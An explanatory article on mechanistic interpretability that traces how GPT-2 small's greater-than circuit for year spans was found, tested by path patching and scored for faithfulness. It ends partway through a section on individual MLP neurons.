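# How GPT-2 small compares years: the greater-than circuit and the limits of circuit faithfulness

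## Background: a language model as a graph of heads and MLPs

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it puts most of its probability on two-digit continuations above 32, so that the war ends after it began. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this behaviour to a circuit, a small set of the model's internal components and the connections between them. The greater-than circuit has since served as a test case for many methods for finding circuits automatically and for checking whether a circuit is right. Both tasks depend on representing the model as a graph and running only part of it.

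### Inside GPT-2 small

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common strings have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones. For example, the year 1700 is a single token, while 1732 becomes "17" followed by "32". The prompt can therefore stop at "17" and leave the model to complete the year.

Each token enters the model as a list of 768 numbers, its embedding, which also encodes the token's position in the text. The model has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each component takes in the current list and adds its own list of 768 numbers to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running sum at each token position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies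 it by an output matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Heads and MLPs do different jobs. An attention head copies information from one token position to another. At each position it computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The dot products of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones determine a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream:

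$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values, and $W_O$ converts the mixture back into 768 numbers. An MLP reads and changes the stream at only one position, using 3,072 internal units called neurons. So the "32" in the example can affect an MLP at the end of the sentence only after some head has copied it there.

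### Why every node feeds every later node

Because components only add to the residual stream, the input to each one is a sum. The MLP in the tenth layer receives the embedding, plus the output of every head and MLP in the nine layers before, plus the outputs of the twelve heads in its own layer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes how to turn these sums into a graph by drawing one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$ wherever the model computes $f(a+b)$. In the resulting computational graph, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it, however many layers lie between. The software that runs GPT-2 keeps one running total instead of tracking these edges separately, but the results are the same.

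Each component rescales the stream before using it, a step called layer normalisation. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so the effect of one incoming edge depends partly on the others. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis, arguing that most of it can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 11, $1 + 13l$ nodes come before layer $l$: the embedding and thirteen components from each earlier layer. Each head has separate inputs from the residual stream for its query, key and value, so every earlier node has three edges to it. The twelve heads of layer $l$ therefore have $36(1 + 13l)$ incoming edges, which adds up to 31,320 over all layers. Each MLP receives the output of the earlier nodes and of the heads in its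 own layer, and the MLPs have 1,014 incoming edges in total. The logits receive the output of the embedding and all 156 components, which adds the remaining 157 edges.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 possible connections from one head to another, or 88% of all edges in the graph. A circuit built mainly from MLPs will look very small as a percentage of edges, partly because it leaves out so many head-to-head connections.

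The number of edges also depends on how finely the graph is divided. Without the split into query, key and value, the graph would have 11,611 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate node for each component at every token position, which gives an average of about 593,000 edges in the same model for one set of prompts. Other graphs use individual neurons within the components as nodes. No single graph is the correct one, and a circuit's size means little without knowing which graph it came from.

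### Running part of the graph

A circuit is a subgraph, running from the input to the logits, that someone claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. Testing the claim requires running the circuit without the rest of the model. But as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a subgraph alone doesn't specify how to do this. Each component computes its output from a sum of inputs, and the terms that come from outside the circuit have to be replaced with something.

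Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the task. The simplest choice is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the typical size of an activation as a kind of constant, so they used an average over many inputs instead. A third option, patching, inserts the value that the same component produced on a different, "corrupted" input. For the year-span sentences, the corrupted input is the same sentence with the start year's last two digits changed to 01, so that almost any end year would be acceptable. Researchers still disagree about which kind of ablation to use, and the choice can change a circuit's score substantially.

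Patching removes only what differs between the two inputs. Both versions of the war sentence call for a two-digit number and concern the same century, so the patched values still carry that information. A circuit found this way explains how the model uses the 32, but not why the model produces a year at all. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

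Patching a node changes everything downstream of it. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10, for example, affects the logits both directly and through the MLP in layer 11, so the direct effect can't be measured separately. Path patching, a technique from Wang and colleagues, replaces the output only along a chosen route. To test the direct effect of MLP 10, the logits receive its corrupted output while MLP 11 still receives the original.

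To run a whole circuit, one patches every edge outside it at once. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ its output in an earlier run on the corrupted input. The input to node $v$ is then

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where the sum covers all edges that lead into $v$. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean input. With none, the logits are those of the corrupted run.

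A toy graph with four nodes illustrates the rule. The input node has the value 4 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one. Node A doubles what it receives. Node B triples the sum of what it receives from the input node and A. The output node adds up the values of the input node, A and B. The circuit in this example is the chain input → A → B → output, which uses three of the graph's six edges and leaves out input → B, input → output and A → output.

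| Run | Input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph, clean input | 4 | 8 | 36 | 48 |
| Full graph, corrupted input | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Chain only | 4 | 8 | 27 | 30 |
| Chain plus input → B | 4 | 8 | 36 | 39 |

In the third row, B receives 8 from A along a circuit edge and the corrupted value 1 from the input, and triples their sum, 9, to get 27. The output node then adds this 27 to the corrupted values 1 and 2. B's 27 matches neither its clean value nor its corrupted one. This is why $z_u$ has to come from the current run, because a node in the circuit may receive partly corrupted input and pass the effect on to later nodes.

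### Scoring a circuit

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run in this way, matches the full model on the task. To put a number on it one needs a measure of task performance. For the year-span sentences this is the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of the rest. Write $m$ for the circuit's performance, $b$ for the full model's on clean inputs, and $b'$ for the full model's on corrupted inputs. The obvious score is the ratio $m/b$. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use a normalised score instead:

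$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

In the toy graph, the chain scores 30/48, or 63%, on the plain ratio and 18/36, or 50%, on the normalised score. An empty circuit would score 25% on the plain ratio and zero on the normalised score.

When $b'$ is negative, the difference runs the other way. This can easily happen with year spans, since a start year of 01 does not rule out the years between 01 and the real start year. Take invented values of $b = 0.8$ and $b' = -0.4$. A circuit with $m = 0.6$ gets 75% on the plain ratio and 83% on the normalised score. A circuit with $m = 0$, which has no preference for later years, gets 0% on the first and 33% on the second, because the corrupted model prefers wrong answers and the circuit does not. The 2023 paper by Hanna and colleagues reports the plain ratio and their 2024 paper reports the normalised score, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

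Either score can exceed 100%. A circuit may do the task better than the full model if it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Whether that is a success depends on the circuit's purpose. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding every part that affects it in either direction. They measure the two separately, and for the second aim a score of 120% is as bad as 80%.

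*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) compares the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's instead of using a task measure. It uses the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

### What faithfulness can miss

Suppose one head adds 2 to the model's score and another subtracts 2. A circuit that leaves out both heads has the same score as the model but gives a wrong account of how the model works. Backup mechanisms cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the right answer alone. Each sub-circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, even though the model uses both.

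For this reason they ask for completeness as well: a circuit should leave out no component that affects the behaviour, including those that work against it. Their test is to remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and see whether the two still agree. If $F$ is average performance, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of components in $C$. In the imaginary model, let $C$ be one of the two sub-circuits and remove all of it. Nothing remains of the circuit, while the model carries on with the other copy. The catch is that the number of possible sets $K$ doubles with each component, so in practice one can only sample them.

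Judging circuits by faithfulness alone can favor a worse explanation, as Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small shows. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. When they removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. Their final circuit, with 26 heads, came within 0.46 of the full model's performance. A cruder version, without these backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1. The fuller circuit matched the model better when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups from both, but a deliberate search still found sets whose removal left the circuit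 and model differing by as much as 3.09.

The last criterion, minimality, is that a circuit should contain no edge whose removal has no effect. Shi and colleagues test this by removing one edge at a time and measuring the change in performance. Completeness and minimality conflict when a model has backups. In the model with twin sub-circuits, a complete circuit includes both twins, so removing any single edge makes no difference. Wang and colleagues, who work with nodes, avoid this problem by requiring only that each node matter after some other set of nodes has been removed. The same circuit can therefore pass one version of minimality and fail another.

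Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov expect that many circuits may reach any given level of faithfulness, but that a circuit that is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". Most studies nonetheless report faithfulness, which is much easier to measure than completeness.

### Where the approach came from

The idea of a circuit comes from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights of the vision model InceptionV1 from simple line detectors to curve detectors, and from those to detectors for more complex shapes. Their nodes were neurons or combinations of neurons with a recognisable meaning, called features, and they could often read the algorithm off the weights. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models in 2021 with the residual-stream view, though they studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs,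 and reported much less success with MLPs. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching and described the circuit for "Mary" and "John", the first large circuit found in a real language model. They too concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs for later. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote that paper, then supervised the work on year spans, in which the MLPs turned out to do the comparing.

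## Finding and testing the year-span circuit (2023)

Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu began this work in REMIX, a research programme run by Redwood Research. They wanted a mathematical task that was simple enough for GPT-2 small and could plausibly appear in ordinary text. A sentence about how long something lasted fits well, because the second year has to be later than the first.

### The prompts

Every prompt has the form "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". Hanna and colleagues used FrameNet, a database of English words grouped by the situations they describe, to find 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as "coma", "dynasty" and "unemployment". XX, the first two digits of both years, ranges from 11 to 17, and YY, the last two digits of the start year, ranges from 02 to 98.

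The limits on YY come from the tokenizer. The year 1700 is a single token, so GPT-2 never receives it as "17" followed by "00" in normal text. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded every start year that has its own token, including the multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining years of each century, so that each prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that the model might naturally produce.

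Seven centuries with 97 values of YY allow at most 679 start years. For its main dataset, the paper gives a pool of 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899, which doesn't fit these limits. This discrepancy matters little because the measures use only YY.

### Two measures of the behaviour

Let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year $y$. The main measure is the probability difference,

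$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

which ranges from −1 to 1. The second is cutoff sharpness,

$$p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

which compares the years on either side of the start year. For a war that began in 1732, this is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has an average probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3%) and an average cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2%). Because probabilities add up to at most one, the model gives wrong years a total probability of no more than about 9% on average. Its most likely continuation is correct on every prompt, and 98.6% of its top five continuations are correct. Probability rises sharply just after the start year and falls 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last in the training data.

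The model can also predict the century. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17", so that the model had to produce a century or a whole year, the 100 most likely tokens held 95% of the probability. Valid continuations accounted for 89% of the total.

Neither measure is enough by itself. A model that answered "99" to every prompt would get a perfect probability difference without comparing anything, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for every start year except 98. The probability difference on a single prompt also depends heavily on the start year. If a model spread its probability evenly over all hundred two-digit years, it would score 94% when YY is 02 and −98% when YY is 98. Over the whole range of start years, the high and low scores nearly cancel, averaging −2%, so the average is much more informative than any single score.

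Probability difference suits a search for components because it is continuous, so it registers small shifts in the model's output. Hanna and colleagues recommend this kind of measure over accuracy, which changes only when the model's answer flips. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how such abilities develop during training, still uses the same formula, with a similar restriction on tokens. It adds an accuracy score that counts a prompt as correct when the difference is positive.

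### Replacing the year along one path

To find out which components matter, Hanna and colleagues changed the year that a component received and measured the change in the probability difference. They took the replacement from the 01-input, the same sentence with YY changed to 01, in order to produce errors. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 will instead raise the probability of years after 1701, including the wrong ones from 02 to 32.

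They also wanted the two inputs to differ as little as possible while still posing the same sort of problem, so that both would activate the same circuit. The drawback is that the replacement is much milder for some prompts than for others. If the true start year is 02, a component that receives 01 has nearly the correct input, but if it is 60, most of the years that the component now promotes are wrong.

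They made the change by path patching, along chosen routes only. In the earlier example of MLP 10, let $a$ be the stream that it reads at the last token position, and $a'$ the same stream on the 01-input. Ignoring layer normalisation and the attention heads of layer 11, the stream that produces the logits is

$$a + f_{10}(a) + f_{11}\big(a + f_{10}(a)\big)$$

where $f_{10}$ and $f_{11}$ are the two MLPs. The output of MLP 10 appears twice, once on its way directly to the logits and once as an input to MLP 11. Patching the direct path changes only the first copy:

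$$a + f_{10}(a') + f_{11}\big(a + f_{10}(a)\big)$$

Patching the path through MLP 11 changes only the second. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalized this procedure in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They duplicate every shared part of the graph until each path from input to output has its own copy of the input, then choose either the true input or the replacement for each copy.

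The same method measures what an earlier component C contributes through MLP 10. Let $c$ be C's output, which is one of the terms in $a$, and let $c'$ be its output on the 01-input. The experimenter replaces both copies of $f_{10}(a)$ with $f_{10}(a - c + c')$ and leaves every other $a$ unchanged. MLP 10 then receives C's output for 1701, while the logits and MLP 11 still receive C's original output directly.

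### Working backwards from the logits

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Since the final stream is a sum, they could test each head and MLP for a direct contribution to the logits by patching them one at a time. They patched only at the last token position, because components at other positions can't affect the next-token logits directly. They ignored the token embedding, which at that position contains the century but not YY. To save computation, they used a smaller set of 490 prompts, about five for each start year.

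MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and a9.h1 (layer 9, head 1, both counted from zero) had the largest direct effects. The MLPs depend on heads for the start year, so the next step was to look for components that act through these four MLPs, starting with the last one, MLP 11.

The number of routes grows at each step back. A component has one route to the logits through MLP 11 and two through MLP 10, since MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11. It has four routes through MLP 9 and eight through MLP 8, counting only those that continue through the late MLPs. At each step, Hanna and colleagues simultaneously patched all the routes they were considering.

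| Where the patched component acts | Components with the largest effects |
|---|---|
| Directly on the logits | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; a9.h1 |
| Through MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| Through MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| Through MLP 9 | MLP 8; a9.h1 |
| Through MLP 8 | a8.h11, a8.h8, a7.h10, a6.h9, a5.h5 and a5.h1 |

The circuit therefore has four MLPs and seven heads, or 11 of the model's 156 components. Broadly, the heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. Many of the heads also had weaker direct effects on the logits, so Hanna and colleagues included the connections from those heads to the logits. The path-patching experiments took no more than an hour on a single GPU.

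A poster by Hanna and colleagues shows eight heads, adding a6.h1 to the paper's list. The paper describes a6.h1 as a head outside the original circuit that the model uses for a different kind of prompt, a rising series of years.

Hanna and colleagues reasoned that they would not miss any contributor if they checked everything that writes to the final stream. This is nearly right for the first step, which changes only the direct path, so later components can't compensate as the backup heads did in Wang and colleagues' study of "Mary" and "John". But the search patches one component at a time and measures a difference in probability, which saturates. If several components together push almost all the probability onto later years, removing any one of them may barely change the score, even though each contributes a good deal to the logits, so the search can overlook the whole group.

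### Testing the whole circuit

Showing that each component matters does not show that they are sufficient together, so Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit on the larger dataset. They sent the true input only along the circuit's paths and the 01-input along the rest. The late MLPs therefore received the true year from the seven heads and from one another, and the year 01 from all their other inputs.

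The circuit's probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. The paper gives this as 89.5% of the original, although 72.7/81.7 is 89.0%. The model keeps most of its preference for later years, even though most of the input to the late MLPs and the logits comes from a sentence with the wrong start year.

Cutoff sharpness at the start year rose from 6.0% for the full model to 8% for the circuit. Hanna and colleagues present this as a good sign, but it also means that the circuit's predictions are not a slightly weaker copy of the model's. The components outside the circuit make the cutoff less sharp when they are given the true year than when they are given the year 01, so they affect the behaviour in a way that the circuit leaves out.

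Averages can hide larger differences on individual prompts. If a circuit scored ten points too high on half the prompts and ten points too low on the other half, its average would match the model's exactly. To prevent such cancellation, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measuring the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging. They add that even this average can conceal a few prompts on which the circuit fails badly, perhaps because the model handles them by another mechanism. The figure of 72.7% is a comparison of averages, so it can't rule out either problem.

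Hanna and colleagues then reversed the experiment, giving the circuit the 01-input and the rest of the model the true input. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, which means that at most 32% of the probability was on correct years. They concluded that the circuit is necessary for the task as well as mostly sufficient.

How much this second test shows depends on what the 01-input does. In their 2024 paper, Hanna and colleagues write that it leads models to give years before the true start year. Conmy and colleagues instead describe the 01 sentences as having no bias against any particular two-digit ending, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the change to 01 as removing the lower bound, which would mean that the replacement takes information away. The negative score fits Hanna and colleagues' account better. A circuit that receives 01 still works, and pushes the model towards years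 that are too early. The reversed test therefore shows that the rest of the model can't outweigh a circuit given the wrong start year. It doesn't show what the rest would do if the circuit contributed nothing either way. Some other component might still push towards later years, but too weakly to outweigh eleven components whose input year is 1701.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares the settings of the first test with those of similar tests from other studies. Hanna and colleagues ablated paths at all token positions, using values from a corrupted input. Wang and colleagues, testing the "Mary" and "John" circuit, ablated whole heads at specific positions, using average values. Percentages from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly.

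### What stayed intact in the main test

The circuit in the main test begins at the seven heads, not at the words of the prompt. The experiment controls where these heads send their outputs, but their input is the residual stream from an ordinary run on the true sentence, so their queries, keys and values are all correct. For a9.h1, that stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 117 components in layers 0 to 8. Any of these may help prepare the information the head passes on, although only a few are in the circuit.

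Components outside the circuit also keep the information that the two sentences share. This includes the century, the need for a two-digit number, and the noun, which perhaps indicates roughly how long a siege or a marriage lasts.

The 72.7% therefore supports only the claim that, once the seven heads have read a fully processed prompt, their outputs and the four late MLPs are enough to recover most of the preference for later years. It doesn't show that these eleven components do the whole task, because the main test doesn't examine how the model turns the token "32" into something those heads can use. The result is also specific to the dataset, since the search and the test used the same sentence template. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of prompts as part of the definition of a behaviour, because an account that works on one set of inputs may fail on another.

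### Tracing the year back to the tokens

Hanna and colleagues address the first part of the computation in an appendix. How strongly the heads attend to YY varies with the year, and is rather low when YY is 01, so their queries and keys need explaining as well as their values. Giving the queries and keys the 01-input reduced performance by 15% relative to the circuit from the main test, while giving the values the 01-input disrupted the circuit's performance entirely.

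They therefore focused on the values at the YY position and searched backwards again. The main influences were MLPs 0, 1, 2 and 3 and three heads in the first layer (a0.h1, a0.h3 and a0.h5). The later MLPs in this group build on the earlier ones and on a0.h1, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. MLP 0 does not depend on any head, so it must work mainly from the token embeddings. The influences on the keys were similar.

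With these additions, the circuit has 18 components and extends back to the input tokens. Hanna and colleagues repeated the main test, this time letting true information reach the heads' keys and values only through the early components they had found.

| What receives the true input | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 81.7% | 6.0% |
| The circuit, with everything that the seven heads read | 72.7% | 8% |
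| The extended circuit, with everything that the heads' queries read | 71.5% | 10.5% |
| Everything outside the circuit | −36.6% | not given |

The score fell by only 1.2 points, to 87.5% of the full model's. This is good evidence that a few early components supply nearly all of what the heads need for their keys and values. However, cutoff sharpness moved even further from the full model's.

The extended test leaves out the queries, which is a large exception. Hanna and colleagues found that different components influence the queries, but they didn't investigate those components and gave the queries the true input throughout. The heads form these queries at the end of the sentence, where the current token is only the century. If a query contains anything about YY, an earlier head must have moved it there, and the extended circuit doesn't explain how. The 15% loss is for queries and keys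 together, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour depends on the queries alone.

Conmy and colleagues encountered this gap when they rebuilt the extended circuit as a list of edges for their work on automated searches. If they had included every early connection to the queries, those connections would have made up more than half of the circuit, so they compromised by connecting only the early MLPs to the queries. The resulting circuit has 262 edges, less than 1% of the graph. On a random sample of 100 prompts, it scored 72%, compared with 84% for the full model, and its KL divergence from the model was 0.078.

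That is 86% of the full model's score, close to the 87.5% in the original extended test, even though the queries now receive far less true information. So the connections that Hanna and colleagues left unexplained may matter less than one would expect from how many there are. But the sample was small, and the two versions may differ in other edges.

The published diagram shows groups of components, so Conmy and colleagues also had to decide which individual edges it implied. Where it links two groups, they connected every member of one to every member of the other. The function documented in *greaterthan official*, part of the auto_circuit library for circuit experiments, bases its edges on their code. The circuit doesn't specify token positions, so if a user asks for a graph divided by position, the function includes each edge at every position in the sentence.

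## What the heads and MLPs do (2023)

The search and the test of the whole circuit show that the seven heads and four late MLPs matter, but not what each one contributes. To find out, Hanna and colleagues translated the components' outputs into the model's vocabulary, then examined the individual neurons of one MLP. Their results explain fairly clearly how the late MLPs raise the scores of the right years, but much less completely how the neurons come to respond to the start year as they do.

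### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's output matrix to the residual stream after earlier layers, as if the model ended there. The middle layers often already gave a good guess at the next token. This wasn't guaranteed to work, since a model could store its intermediate results in a form unrelated to its output. nostalgebraist's explanation is that each layer only adds to the stream, so the layers tend to keep the same coordinates.

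Hanna and colleagues instead apply the lens to the output of a single head or MLP. They multiply its 768 numbers by the output matrix to get one number for each token, which estimates how much the component raises or lowers that token's logit. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the token's odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Repeating this for every start year gives a table with one row per start year and one column per possible end year. A component that favours late years regardless of the start year produces vertical stripes, and one that repeats the start year produces a diagonal line. A perfect comparison produces a triangle, with high values in every cell to the right of the diagonal.

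GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed its input tokens and to produce its output, so a high value for "32" may count towards 32 as the answer, or it may give later components a record of the start year. The lens can also miss information. nostalgebraist warned that it reveals only part of what the activations contain, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A component early in the circuit may write something that later MLPs use but that the output matrix does not translate into a recognisable token.

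### Layer normalisation and the check by direct effects

The lens also skips the last layer normalisation, where GPT-2 divides the final residual stream by its standard deviation. All the components contribute to that standard deviation, so each one's true effect on the logits depends on the others.

Hanna and colleagues therefore checked their results against each component's direct effect, which is how much the logits change when the component's direct path to them receives the 01-input. The logits go through layer normalisation both before and after patching, so this check includes that step, which the logit lens leaves out.

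A little algebra shows how the two methods are related. Let $r$ be the final stream, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $W_U$ the output matrix. Leaving out constant terms, the logits are $\ell = W_U r/\sigma$. If patching changes a component's output from $c$ to $c'$, and the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the logits change by

$$\ell - \ell' = \frac{1}{\sigma'}\,W_U(c-c') + \left(1-\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\right)\ell$$

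The direct effect is thus a rescaled logit lens of the change $c - c'$, plus a multiple of the model's own logits. Because those logits already favour later years, a component that only changed the scale of the residual stream could appear to compare years.

Direct effects and the logit lens gave essentially the same patterns for the three most important neurons in MLP 10, differing only in magnitude. The same was true of the top ten neurons, whether Hanna and colleagues added up their separate effects or patched all ten at once. Agreement is easiest to get here because a few neurons barely change the standard deviation of the residual stream, while whole heads and MLPs can change it more. Hanna and colleagues report that direct effects also reproduce their results for heads and MLPs, but they show examples only for neurons.

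In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the problem for all the heads of GPT-2 small. They estimated each head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the scaling factor held fixed, then compared this with the change in that logit when they deleted the head's output and recalculated the factor. On 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

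Deleting a head's output disturbs the residual stream more than changing the start year to 01 does, so the errors for the year-span circuit may well be smaller. Baroni and colleagues' result is still a good reason to trust the patterns in Hanna and colleagues' tables more than the exact values.

### The heads copy the start year

At the last token position, the heads in the circuit attend to YY. The logit lens shows a diagonal line in their outputs, which means they raise the logit of YY itself. When the start year is 1732, for example, they raise the logit of "32" more than that of any other token in the 50,257-token vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs can use it.

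The two example heads are a7.h10 and a8.h11. The captions under the attention patterns and logit-lens tables swap the head numbers, giving a7.h11 and a8.h10. The numbers in the text are correct, since they match the search results and the poster by Hanna and colleagues.

Evidence from another task supports the copying role. In an April 2023 post, *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied sentences such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". When they applied the logit lens to single heads, a6.h9 gave the current day an average probability of 81%, and a7.h10 gave it 41%. Both heads also belong to the year-span circuit.

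How the heads find YY is less clear. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the matrix that determines a head's attention into separate directions. In a9.h1, several of these directions contribute to the attention on YY. In a6.h9, a single direction appears to pick out the second number in the prompt, which is YY.

Copying YY does not by itself favour a right answer, because the probability difference counts 32 as wrong after 1732. Giving a head the 01-input would only move its spike from one wrong year to another. But a9.h1 has one of the largest direct effects on the logits, so it probably does something besides copying.

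The post by Gould and colleagues suggests what this might be. In their sentences about days, a9.h1 was the only head that consistently raised the next day above all the others, and it did much the same with months and numbers. If it does the same with years, it raises 33 after 1732, which is a correct answer. Hanna and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this effect.

Gould, Ong and colleagues later named heads of this kind in *Successor Heads* (2023). Some web pages wrongly credit the idea to the year-span study. For example, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* claims that Hanna and colleagues explained the task by "successor heads" whose weights encode the order of the years, and it leaves the MLPs out of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues make no such claim about the heads and attribute the comparison to the MLPs. A head that favoured only the next year couldn't explain the behaviour,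 since the model favours a range of later years.

### The late MLPs raise later years

The tables for MLPs 9 and 10 are triangular because, whatever the start year, these MLPs raise the logits of the years after it. MLP 11 does something similar, but only for roughly the first 50 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues suggest that it enforces a maximum duration for the event. This can't fully explain why the model gives short spans higher probabilities, because the probabilities already fall 15 to 20 years after the start year. The rest of the decline must come from differences in how much these MLPs raise each later year, or from other components.

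MLP 8's table, by contrast, has a diagonal line but no triangle, even though the search identified MLP 8 as important. To find out why, Hanna and colleagues gave the 01-input either to MLP 8's direct path to the logits or to its paths through the later MLPs. They did the same for MLPs 9 and 10.

| Component | Drop in performance from patching the direct path | Drop from patching the paths through later MLPs |
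|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | not given | no such paths |

MLP 8 therefore acts mainly by changing the input to the later MLPs, MLP 10 acts mainly on the logits, and MLP 9 does both about equally. Hanna and colleagues describe MLPs 9, 10 and 11 as computing the comparison together and in steps.

The percentages are not shares of a total. The direct drops for MLPs 8, 9 and 10 already add up to 98%, which would leave almost nothing for MLP 11 and a9.h1. One reason is that an MLP run on the 01-input raises years that are too early, so patching it can cause a drop larger than its normal contribution. Probabilities also saturate, so the effects of separate patches need not add up.

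These experiments show where MLP 8's influence goes, but not what it consists of. The diagonal line suggests that MLP 8 repeats or strengthens the record of the start year. It may also prepare the year in some other way that the logit lens can't show.

Later descriptions of the circuit often omit these differences. For instance, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes all four MLPs as one group that directly boosts every year greater than YY. This description fits MLPs 9 and 10 well, but it doesn't fit MLP 8, and it leaves out the limited range of MLP 11.

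### Inside MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues chose MLP 10 for a closer look because it contributes directly to the comparison. For an input $x$, the output of its 3,072 neurons is

$$\text{MLP}_{10}(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{3072} a_k(x)\,w_k$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$, a single number that depends on the input. The vector $w_k$ is a fixed list of 768 numbers, and $b$ is a constant. Each neuron therefore adds its own vector $w_k$ to the stream, multiplied by its activation.

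Hanna and colleagues ranked the neurons by patching each one's direct path to the logits with the 01-input and measuring the change in the probability difference. For most neurons, the change was close to zero. They then applied the logit lens to the neurons with the largest effects.

None of these neurons produces a triangle. The third most important one contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The fourth makes later years more likely whatever the start year. Its activation must still vary somewhat with the start year, because otherwise replacing it with its value for 01 would have had no effect. The tenth makes all years less likely when the start year is among the last ten or so. This may help because most years would then be wrong answers, so shifting probability to tokens that are not years reduces the total probability of wrong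 answers.

When Hanna and colleagues added the contributions of the top ten neurons, the resulting table was an imperfect version of greater-than, and adding more neurons made it sharper. The tables for the top 100 and the top 200 (about 6.5% of the total) resemble that of the whole MLP, with a consistent step up between YY and the year after it. Hanna and colleagues judge the resemblance from the tables and don't report how well the model performs with only these neurons. They also see the comparison spread over many neurons in the other MLPs.

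### Why one neuron cannot compare years

As Hanna and colleagues point out, a neuron's activation can only scale its effect on the logits, not change the shape of that effect. The right shape depends on the start year, since the logit for 40 should be high when the start year is 1732 and low when it is 1750.

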